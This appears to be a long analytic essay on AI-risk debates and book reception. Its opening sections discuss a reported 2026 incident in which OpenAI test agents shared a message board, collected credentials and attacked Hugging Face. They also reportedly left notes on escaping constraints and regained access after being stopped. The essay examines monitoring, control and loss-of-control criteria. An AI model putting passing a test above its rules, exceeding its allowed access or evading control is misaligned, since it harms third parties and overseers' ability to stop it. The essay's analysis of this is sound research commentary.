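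The attack supports step 3 of the six-step case, that training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve security problems within the rules, but they put passing the test above the rules.

It also supports the first half of step 4, that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain resources and resist shutdown. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access because these might be useful to the group. The evidence that agents resist shutdown is much weaker. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that one agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints. That is worrying if true, but it is not an attempt to resist shutdown.

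Step 5, that such a system could defeat human control, fits the incident least well. The agents got past some controls and worked for days before OpenAI noticed, but OpenAI could then stop them because their models ran on its computers. The attack had already faded on July 12, when many agents' runs ended at once for reasons METR could not determine.

### Mismanagement, a normal accident or publicity

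Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says basic engineering practice "could have perfectly prevented this incident". The security company Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also argues that the attack is alarming for reasons other than those OpenAI gives. OpenAI's own reports provide most of the evidence for this view, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with that evidence.

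| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders handling the July 5 alert did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
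| July 5 | Staff found that someone or something had taken over the shared service | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The table is strong evidence of negligence, but negligence doesn't rule out misalignment. Weak monitoring explains how the agents got so far, but not why nine in ten of those on the board joined an attack that some of them had described as out of bounds.

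*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) compares the attack with the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to gauge the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself so many times that it overwhelmed some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. The shock led to the first national team for responding to computer emergencies. The foundation hopes for the same result now, because defenders learn more from an accident at a company that publishes its findings than they would from an enemy's attack.

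The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, that complex systems fail unexpectedly even under flawless management. This contradicts Khlaaf, who thinks good management would have been enough. The phrase is also less comforting than it sounds, because Perrow wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning technologies that fail this way. The comparison with the Morris worm is even weaker. The worm kept doing what Morris had written, including the bug, while the agents changed their methods when something blocked them. After OpenAI erased their first message board, new agents built another within days.

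Willison (2026) links to a commentary that asks whether the incident was the first runaway agent "or a very bad marketing stunt". Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports the same suspicion and notes that OpenAI had told the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". But Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. For this to be a stunt, OpenAI would have had to stage a crime against another company and let that company announce it first. Khlaaf makes a more plausible charge, that describing the models as autonomous lets OpenAI escape blame and makes its products look powerful. This may well be true of the company's choice of words, but it doesn't change what the agents did.

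### What the skeptical authors have said

Marcus went on PBS News on August 31 to discuss the attack. He said the systems were clearly "getting stronger and more powerful" and that OpenAI "really screwed up" by neglecting containment and monitoring. He asked for industry standards that change as the technology does, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

He also said that the systems are "fundamentally not actually that smart" and can't understand an instruction not to steal credentials. Yet in the same interview he read aloud the agent's remark that its attack was arguably unauthorized. An agent that can label an action as forbidden and still carry it out doesn't fail because it misunderstands the rule, so the better comprehension Marcus has asked for since *Rebooting AI* would not fix the problem.

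Bender and Hanna had published nothing about the attack in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, by August 24. Its most recent post, from June 25, advised readers on how to talk about AI without making it sound human. In February they had dismissed excitement about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "pure" hype. They would probably object to much of the language about the attack, including "swarm" and "rogue". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* makes a similar objection in its subtitle, which changes "stochastic parrots" to "Stochastic Flocks". Their insistence on holding the deploying company responsible fits the case well, but their argument that a threat requires a machine with a mind does not.

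The attack tests what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, though it is unclear whether they have commented on it. They expected bad behavior to show up early, in low-stakes work, and it did, in training runs in May. They also expected owners to correct it before it mattered, but OpenAI did not. The evidence is more favorable to their proposed remedies. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's usual instructions and the software around the model can reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that the automatic reviewer it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If these results hold outside OpenAI's own tests, control can work without perfect alignment, as long as the controls are turned on.

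Hugging Face's defense also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's long-standing warning that restricting AI can disarm defenders. The company says it detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with AI. According to Platformer, it had to use Chinese models that anyone can download, because it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models for the job.

### Telling an accident from a loss of control

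The attack shows that agents can pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people who had nothing to do with the test. It cannot show whether such agents could permanently defeat human control, because these agents were only trying to pass a test. Their success against Hugging Face and their failure to escape are therefore both weak evidence about whether they could have done so.

Astral Codex Ten cites policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. It puts the Hugging Face attack in the first category. In a normal accident, the behavior ends once the operators know about it and act, and it becomes rarer as they improve their safeguards. In a loss of control, the system keeps running or regains its access after people try to stop it, because it took steps to do so, such as copying itself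 to computers its owner can't reach. An earlier sign of a loss of control would be agents altering records to deceive the people watching them, rather than an automated scorer.

Two events in July resembled resistance to shutdown, although neither group of agents was resisting it. The agents that rebuilt the message board had trained while the first one existed, so they kept the habit of using one after it was erased. On July 19, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to the shared service with material that earlier agents had left behind. Both events show that stopping one set of agents may not be enough to stop the behavior.

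Outsiders can apply this test only if companies disclose what happened after they intervened. METR's investigation covered events up to July 13, six days before OpenAI began shutting the agents down. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the days that matter most for judging whether the agents could be controlled.

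## Debates: exchanges between the authors and AI safety researchers

Twenty months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether people could control such systems. Kokotajlo, a philosopher, had left his job as a forecaster at OpenAI earlier in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Borel and Rothschild (2024) interviewed the two men separately and then brought them together for *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, an episode of the science magazine Undark's podcast.

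Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 20 percent and the chance of some kind of catastrophe at about 70 percent. He gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Narayanan gave it at most a 1 percent chance by 2029 or 2030, and said he could more easily believe one in a million than 50 percent. Both men defined AGI as AI that can do any economically valuable task, so their disagreement was not about the definition.

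Narayanan said that an LLM plays reasonable chess because the web holds billions of recorded games. He argued that a person could adapt if the rook's move were changed, but an LLM could not. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, suggests that this argument no longer holds. He also argued that a system able to do AI research would still lack the skills of thousands of other professions, which has not been tested yet.

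Narayanan and Kokotajlo agreed on more than either had expected. Both wanted laws requiring AI companies to tell the public what their systems can do. When Narayanan said that a society relying on alignment for its safety has "already lost", Kokotajlo wondered whether two years at OpenAI had lowered his own standards.

### How fast superintelligence would change the world

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over the coding and then all the research at a leading company, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI wipes out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" happened to come out two weeks later, and readers began to treat the two as opposites.

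Narayanan and Kokotajlo debated again that June for the Limitless Podcast. According to the transcript in Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), both expected 2027 to look much like 2025, but they disagreed about what happens next. Kokotajlo thinks large numbers of superintelligent systems could automate the economy in about a year, while Narayanan thinks change on that scale takes decades.

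Narayanan asked why machines only slightly better than the best people would speed things up so much. Kokotajlo replied that AI research would go about 25 times as fast. His team had asked researchers how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down. AI systems doing research at thirty times human speed on the same hardware are like a company that runs thirty times as fast with a thirtieth of the computing power. If that shortage made the company three times slower, for example, the net gain would be tenfold. The method is sensible, but it relies on researchers guessing how they would cope with a shortage few have experienced.

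For the rest of the economy, Kokotajlo pointed to the gap between good and excellent companies. He thinks SpaceX gets things done about five times as fast as Boeing, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the best company so far had already reached the limit. Narayanan answered that speeding up one step only moves the delay to another. People once expected the internet to make office work ten times as productive because nobody would have to visit a library, but looking things up was only one part of the job. Kokotajlo's comparison partly addresses this objection, since SpaceX also has to deal with delays at every step, but a company can redesign its factories more easily than a society can change its laws and habits.

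Narayanan also worried that AI 2027 could help cause the race it describes, if each government comes to believe that the other will build superintelligence regardless. Kokotajlo said this was his biggest concern about the scenario. He had taken the risk of publishing because the companies were aiming for superintelligence anyway and would make the argument about China themselves.

They came closest to the main disagreement when the host asked about capability and power. Narayanan thinks banks, hospitals and government agencies can use very capable systems without giving those systems authority. Kokotajlo agreed that this is possible in principle, but in practice he expects a company with superintelligence to persuade the government to remove the limits. He called this a prediction about politics more than technology. Narayanan thinks public opposition could prevent the limits from being removed.

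### Alexander's six objections

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project dispute six claims from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in a long reply, "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025).

The first dispute is over Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Alexander and his colleagues say the pair studied the most cautious institutions, such as courts and hospitals buying risk scores, while individual doctors and lawyers started using ChatGPT on their own. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys probably asked different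 questions of different doctors, and until someone reconciles them, neither side can claim to know how fast medicine is changing. Alexander's stronger point is that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor left the military out of their essay.

The second claim is that the real world limits how fast AI can learn. Alexander and his colleagues argue that self-driving cars took two decades because present systems need so much data. They expect that need to fall, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners may be reusing abilities that evolution gave them. The objection to the example is fair, but a model can also bring skills from earlier training to a new task.

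Alexander and his colleagues next argue against the idea that superintelligence is too vague to discuss. People can argue about whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, they write, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. They also see no reason to think human forecasters are already near the limit of what is possible, since each generation has done better than the last, though they concede in a footnote that the limit could be anywhere, including the present level. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never tied human ability to biology. Better tools make people better forecasters, they say, so the fair comparison is between AI and trained people who use simple tools. This explains their prediction, which fails if those people one day add nothing to the machine's answer.

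The rebuttal borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens to argue against relying on control without alignment. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but nothing protects them from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Agencies that face such opponents also check the loyalty of their own staff, which is the equivalent of alignment. The analogy is good, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor too, because spy agencies also give each employee access only to the secrets the job requires, which is one of the controls they recommend for AI.

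The fifth dispute concerns "speculative" risks, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as those whose true probability might turn out to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which had about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until better measurements removed the doubt. They count AI catastrophe as speculative, but not nuclear war. Alexander and his colleagues reply that forecasts of nuclear war are hardly firmer. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent and a quarter put it above 40 percent. Alexander's group also points out that in March 2020 many people dismissed a COVID pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. One case chosen in hindsight proves little, but it does show that calling a risk "speculative" is a poor reason to wait when waiting is harmful.

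Finally, Alexander and his colleagues object to putting off action on distant risks. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for what comes after "normal" AI, so their critics guess 50 to 100 years, based on the pair's comparison with industrialization. Even on that timeline, the critics argue, some early precautions are worth taking, just as doctors should have prescribed antibiotics more sparingly decades ago. They still count Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", since both groups want transparency rules, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

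### Why a middle position is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought Alexander had mostly talked past them. The AI Futures Project sees recursive self-improvement as the main disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay hardly discussed it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. The AI 2027 team also kept asking them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are meaningful only to someone who already believes the technology will decide the outcome.

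They say this makes compromise difficult. Each view is a connected account of how technology affects society, so a person who takes pieces from both may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For the same reason, they admit that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

Narayanan and Kapoor undercut this argument in the same post, where they write that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, so a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. Thompson does this and takes a middle position.

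Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations, and had held eight to ten in the previous year. Participants can ask naive questions because an editor cuts the recording before anyone else hears it. The format also lets them take up one issue at a time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss whether AI has to fail in real conditions before it can learn to work in them. Cotra separates two possible causes of delay: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to serve as test subjects. The wait for data should shrink if AI learns from fewer examples, but people's reluctance may not.

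### What both sides signed

In July 2025 a Washington think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, brought members of both camps together for two days to look for strong disagreements about the next few years. They were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen revised until it fitted their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

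In its eleven points, "strong AGI" means systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides signed | What they left in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually. | Whether this stops being true somewhat before strong AGI |
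| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be normal. | Whether a company could build it without long experience in the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI will match or beat experts on most existing ones in the next few years. | How much this reveals about real work |
| Reliability | Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks then. | Whether the flaws last about ten years at most or much longer |
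| Size of the effects | AI will matter at least as much as the internet. | Whether something far bigger will soon follow |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and it must not be the last line of defense. | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not control them by itself. | Whether later AI could earn that role |
| Transparency | Developers should disclose safety measures and accept independent audits. | None stated |
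| Government | It needs staff who can follow the technology. | None stated |
| Use in the economy | Wider use is generally good. | None stated |
| Secret self-improvement | Rapid gains in secret would be dangerous. | Whether self-improvement would speed up or stall |

A signed statement records what each side believed on a given date, which a podcast rarely does. But several predictions in this one can't be proven wrong, because they say only that something is possible. The signatories call it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat the best people on every benchmark in the technical reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and "possible" that in 2029 AI will still be unfit for settings that demand very high reliability. The Undark episode had produced a sharper test, 50 percent against 1 percent, by having one guest question the other.

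Their firmer predictions can be proved wrong. Progress on benchmarks has so far gone as they expected, even on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation had not fully released when they signed. They also predicted that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical proofs of 2026 already cast some doubt on the prediction about science. Defenders of that prediction can say that mathematicians chose the problems or that mathematics isn't science, but the statement doesn't define "independently".

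One reader pointed out that the statement also doesn't say what evidence would make either side give up its view. The signatories were still working on measures to distinguish the two futures. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks, into an early warning system for abilities that could have large effects.

### Biological weapons and the chess players

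In May 2026 the blogger oliviahelens made the case against Narayanan and Kapoor again, with newer evidence, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which also ran on LessWrong. The post concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035, but argues that the slowness of institutions reveals little about the technology.

The blogger considers engineered disease the most concrete route to catastrophe. AI only has to make designing and producing a pathogen easier for people who already want to do so, without acting on its own or wanting anything. Governments will have the best models even if companies keep them from the public. The blogger says current models already help significantly but gives no measurement of how much.

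This argument is stronger than most because it doesn't depend on step 3 or step 4 of the six-step case. The post is wrong, though, that Narayanan and Kapoor do nothing to address the danger, because their proposals for resilience include screening orders for synthetic DNA. AI as Normal Technology bases its argument about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Whether defense can keep up is a harder question, because a software company can release a fix within hours, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. The history of computer security that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is therefore a poor guide to disease.

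The blogger also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people using AI will stay ahead of AI alone. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat any computer. The blogger writes that the person had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor call chess a special case, but the blogger replies that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, reached about 90 percent accuracy where earlier methods had stalled at about 40. The blogger also cites a Forecasting Research Institute estimate that models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That estimate still supports the blogger, though it is about half a year later than the institute had projected in October 2025.

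### Marcus and the safety writers

Marcus's arguments with Alexander since 2022 have mostly been about the AI errors Marcus publishes and whether larger models will fix them. In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader of Astral Codex Ten that within three years image generators would correctly draw most of a short list of odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. He claimed victory in July 2025. Marcus and Davis replied that the generators still failed on other prompts. The bet settled the question Alexander had written down, but no fixed list can satisfy Marcus, because his complaint is about prompts nobody has listed in advance.

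In October 2025, Marcus co-authored "A Definition of AGI" with Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organized the 2023 statement on extinction. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten mental abilities. GPT-4 got 27 percent and GPT-5 just under 60. Marcus and people who fear extinction therefore share a scale for measuring progress toward AGI, although the choice and weighting of the ten abilities are open to dispute.

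Marcus, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares their worry that nobody can make LLMs reliably do what people want, but he puts the chance of extinction at only about 3 percent. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Marcus doubts that present methods can produce one, so he could accept their claim and still expect no catastrophe soon. Their claim might also not apply to the hybrid systems he prefers, but he would have to show that such systems are easier to align.

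### Which debates Bender and Hanna refuse

In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California. The topic was whether chatbots understand language, which is Bender's own subject, and not extinction. Bubeck, an advocate of the technology's abilities, had led a 2023 paper that claimed to find "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

Bender told New York magazine in 2023 that she would not converse with people who do not accept her humanity as a starting point. This rules out anyone who answers the stochastic parrot argument by saying that people may be parrots too. She and Hanna also reject the premise that their concerns and those of AI safety researchers lie on one scale, because they think the researchers' scenarios are fake. In their view, debating whether a fantasy is 5 or 50 percent likely would make it look respectable.

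Bender's condition is understandable as a matter of dignity, but refusing the wider debate means that readers of *The AI Con* never see how she and Hanna would answer Carlsmith. Bender and Hanna's practical demands are closer to those of AI safety researchers than their tone implies. When Bender, Gebru and their co-authors criticized the pause letter in March 2023, they asked for laws that enforce transparency, and Narayanan and Kokotajlo agreed on much the same thing the following year.

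### Whose views changed

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen all moved their forecasts later. In 2024 Kokotajlo gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2027. His median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and 2030 for strong AGI in the joint statement. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They attribute the changes to events and improvements to their forecasting model, and don't mention the debates. In a conversation with either Narayanan or Kapoor, Kokotajlo conceded that his 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 had mostly been wrong about the direction of social changes. Narayanan and Kapoor call the forecast's technical predictions "eerily accurate".

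Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the impression that AI spreads unusually fast to a bias that makes any current change feel larger than past ones. They now think there is a real difference, because a new ability reaches hundreds of millions of people at once and each of them has to decide whether to use it. They still believe actual use grows slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis when discussing AI self-improvement. In a September 2025 footnote, they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul the following July, Narayanan (2026) included the same condition in his first argument, that the framework is correct and useful unless a discontinuity occurs. His second argument explained why he isn't losing sleep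 over recursive self-improvement.

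## Sales figures, bestseller lists and reviews

Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their critics argued mostly on podcasts and in newsletters, for people who already followed AI, while the books were aimed at everyone else. Several skeptics say that talk of doom spreads because it sells AI products. Book sales don't test that claim, but they do offer limited evidence of whether the public prefers warnings about AI to skepticism about them. The best comparison is Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published in September 2025, four months after *The AI Con*.

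### What the measures count

The New York Times collects sales reports from booksellers in confidence and ranks titles without publishing the number of copies sold. A book's rank shows only that it outsold the books below it in its category that week. The lists also appear about two weeks after the sales they rank. *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025), from the October 26 issue, ranks sales for the week ending October 11.

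Preorders count toward a book's first week, so a loyal following can lift a new title onto the list. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares gave supporters this reason to order early. Another appeal, *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said that American preorders count most and that bulk orders, such as those of more than fifty copies, can count against a book. Drop Site News reported a publishing source's view that the newspaper probably counts an order when it ships. In Drop Site's example, a book had sold more than 20,000 copies from a printing of 7,500, so the rest would count only after the next printing. These are all outsiders' accounts, and the newspaper doesn't fully disclose its method.

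BookScan, a commercial service, reports the number of print copies sold. Publishers Weekly (2025), which uses it for its own lists, says the data come from bookstores, wholesalers and distributors across the United States. It is hard to judge a book's sales from its rank alone. According to Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), Kamala Harris's new book sold 170,124 copies in the last full week of September, four times as many as the book in second place, while the book in 25th place sold 3,694. In Britain, the Sunday Times ranks books with Nielsen BookScan data and prints the number sold, which makes its rankings easier to interpret.

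A publisher can call almost any book a bestseller, including one that briefly led a narrow category at an online shop. Readers can check the claim when it specifies a list. The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Apple Books calls it an "instant New York Times bestseller". The education writer Audrey Watters calls *AI Snake Oil* a "2024 bestseller" in a talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), without naming a list.

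Ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers review books, are only a rough substitute for sales figures. Members can rate a book they borrowed or never finished, and the number of ratings keeps growing while the book is in circulation. One member reviewed *AI Snake Oil* from an advance copy four weeks before it went on sale.

### How many copies the books sold

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the New York Times list dated October 5, 2025, which covers its first week on sale. It came eighth in hardcover nonfiction and seventh in the combined print and e-book ranking, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. It did not make Publishers Weekly's hardcover top ten for the same week. Publishers Weekly ranks all hardcover nonfiction together, and five of its ten titles were cookbooks, diet advice or self-help, which the New York Times puts on a separate list.

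Yudkowsky and Soares's book sold at most about 9,200 hardcovers in its launch week through the outlets BookScan covers. It was outside the top ten that week, and David McCullough's *History Matters*, in ninth place, sold at most 9,217 copies. That figure comes from subtracting the 5,988 copies *History Matters* sold the following week from its total of 15,205 at the end of that week. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was outside the top 25 in its second week, so it sold no more than 3,694 copies.

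About a week after publication, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *FAQ about the book and our writing* that *AI Snake Oil* had sold roughly 8,000 copies. They don't say whether that includes e-books or sales abroad. The two launches may have been similar in size, although only one of the books is documented as having made the New York Times list.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave about fifty talks and interviews in two months to promote their book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, ran a launch campaign for theirs. MIRI later reported in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. The book may still attract donors, but when MIRI wrote that appeal, it needed $6 million and could not yet know whether donors would give it.

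| Book | Published | List placing | Published sales figure | Ratings (date of copy) | Prizes and year-end lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | April 2021 | not found | not found | 932 on Goodreads (March 20, 2026) | not found |
| *AI Snake Oil* | September 2024 | not found | about 8,000 after a week (authors' figure) | 2,126 on Goodreads (March 23, 2026) | not found |
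| *Taming Silicon Valley* | September 2024 | not found | not found | not found | New Yorker, best books of 2024 |
| *The AI Con* | May 2025 | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | June 2026 | not found | not found | not found | not found |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | New York Times: 8th in hardcover nonfiction, 7th in combined print and e-book nonfiction | not found | 78 on Apple Books (February 28, 2026) | New Yorker and Guardian, best books of 2025; Booklist Editors' Choice; New Statesman book of the year |

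The data do not show whether books warning of AI catastrophe sell better than skeptical ones. They include only one bestseller-list placing and one sales figure, for different books, and the ratings come from sites of very different sizes. The ratings do suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor reached more readers than Larson, whose book has fewer than half as many Goodreads ratings despite being on sale more than three times as long. Readers gave the two books similar average ratings, 3.9 and 4.0 stars out of five.

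The publisher also affects sales. Larson, Marcus, and Narayanan and Kapoor published with university presses, which usually have less money for publicity than Little, Brown. *The AI Con* would be the fairest comparison, because it came out in the same year as the Little, Brown book and also had a large commercial publisher, Harper, but its sales are unknown.

Other books about technology have also done well without predicting extinction. Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, a practical guide to working with AI, was on the New York Times bestseller list for weeks from April 2024, according to LLRX. *The Nerd Reich*, a 2026 attack on Silicon Valley's politics, debuted third in hardcover nonfiction, according to its author's newsletter of the same name.

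### What reviewers praised and faulted

Publishers choose the most flattering lines from reviews. The Nile's page for the British edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Ian Leslie of the Observer calling the book "a lot of fun". It omits his conclusion, in which he doubted that superintelligence is imminent or that it would probably end humanity. Most of the available praise for *The AI Con* and *Taming Silicon Valley* comes from pages like this, so comparing the proportions of good and bad reviews would be misleading.

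The title of *AI Snake Oil* is harsher than the book. Shaastra's review, *Good AI, bad AI*, calls the book serious "despite the clickbait title" and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as positive about AI on balance. They had expressed a similar view in their FAQ, calling generative AI useful to nearly all knowledge workers.

Some reviews nevertheless emphasized the failings of chatbots. Publishers Weekly called Narayanan and Kapoor's book a "capable examination of AI's limitations" and summarized their argument that nobody can stop ChatGPT from producing false statements. The Science News review *A new book tackles AI hype* opens with the reviewer searching Google for oceans in the solar system that are not made of water. Google's AI suggested Enceladus, a moon of Saturn known for its saltwater sea. Someone who read only these reviews could easily expect a book against generative AI.

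In *AI is Everywhere*, Khan (2025) commends Narayanan and Kapoor for wisely keeping out of debates about existential risk, although Chapter 5 of their book is about that subject and the publisher's description mentions it. She may have meant only that they avoid speculation. She also argues that extinction talk is a distraction, contrasting the money going to those debates with real problems that remain unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor had abandoned that argument by the time their book came out. They wrote in the FAQ that safety concerns had made AI a political priority and so had increased attention to civil rights.

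Furman, by contrast, admired the chapter on extinction but thought much of the rest was misguided. He objected to a passage that compares the pay of Kenyan data workers, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, with the salaries of OpenAI's engineers, arguing that it should be compared with the pay in other jobs those workers could get. Another Goodreads reviewer had the opposite complaint, that Narayanan and Kapoor were too relaxed about generative AI and ignored its environmental costs.

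Critics of *The AI Con* disagreed mostly about its tone. Kirkus found Bender and Hanna's take "refreshingly contrarian". The Guardian's reviewer, whom Bender and Hanna quote on their website, enjoyed the sarcasm and was persuaded by their case against relying on AI. Publishers Weekly called the book a "scathing takedown" but warned that it sometimes comes close to "an undigested series of anecdotes". That verdict is the most useful of the three because much of the book's evidence consists of case reports.

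The LLRX reviewer, a lawyer who once taught in a poor West Virginia school district, disliked the sarcasm in *The AI Con* and thought *AI Snake Oil* had covered the same ground better seven months earlier. The reviewer's most specific complaint is that Bender and Hanna, on page 97, reject a Wharton professor's claim that AI could do a great deal for equality in education without citing evidence. They appeal instead to the "long history of ed tech", and they don't name the professor, Mollick, or mention his book, which describes how he used AI in his own teaching. The criticism is fair, since their preface promises careful citation, but it concerns one passage in a heavily annotated book. The reviewer also suggests, less fairly, that they consider AI always worthless, though they accept some narrow tools.

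*Taming Silicon Valley* got warmer reviews from the general press than from people who write about policy. The New Yorker named it one of the best books of 2024, though the magazine's short notice mostly summarizes the argument and calls the book a polemic. Penguin Random House also cites a starred review from Kirkus and Publishers Weekly's description of the book as "shrewd and levelheaded". The critical reviews came from Jewell, on the left, and from Rosen in the Washington Free Beacon. Rosen rejected Marcus's complaint about copyright, arguing that AI programs mostly produce new work in an existing style, as human authors do. He also thought developers had made great advances in alignment, which looks optimistic after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

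The best-known reviews of Larson's book date from before ChatGPT. In the Wall Street Journal, David Shaywitz stressed Larson's warning that people were overestimating AI while lowering their idea of human intelligence. Sue Halpern, in the New York Review of Books, found his case convincing that machine learning cannot produce AGI. Some later readers were more critical. One posted a Goodreads review written by ChatGPT to show what the program could do, and in April 2023 added that the book was "entirely irrelevant". Another reader thought that year that ChatGPT had made some of Larson's criticisms obsolete but not the main one.

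*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divided critics more sharply than any of the skeptical books. David Shariatmadari of the Guardian found it clear and urged everyone with an interest in the future to read it, and Tom Whipple of the Times could see no way around its conclusion. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in the Atlantic that Yudkowsky and Soares "are not grifters. They are just wrong." His review weighs against the charge that warnings are a sales pitch, because he rejected their argument but thought they were sincere. The sharpest reviews from inside the AI debate, by Marcus and in Asterisk, also criticized the argument rather than the motive.

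Reception differed by type of outlet more than by politics. Publishers Weekly and Kirkus, whose readers include booksellers and librarians, found merit in both the skeptical books and Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, *If Anyone Builds It*. The Guardian liked both *The AI Con* and *If Anyone Builds It*, and the New Yorker put Marcus on its list one year and Yudkowsky and Soares the next. New Scientist sided with the skeptics. Its reviewers found many of Bender and Hanna's arguments correct, but called Yudkowsky and Soares's case fatally flawed and recommended working on climate change instead. Among conservative publications, the Spectator recommended *If Anyone Builds It*, which argues for halting AI development, while the Free Beacon attacked Marcus for proposing much milder rules.

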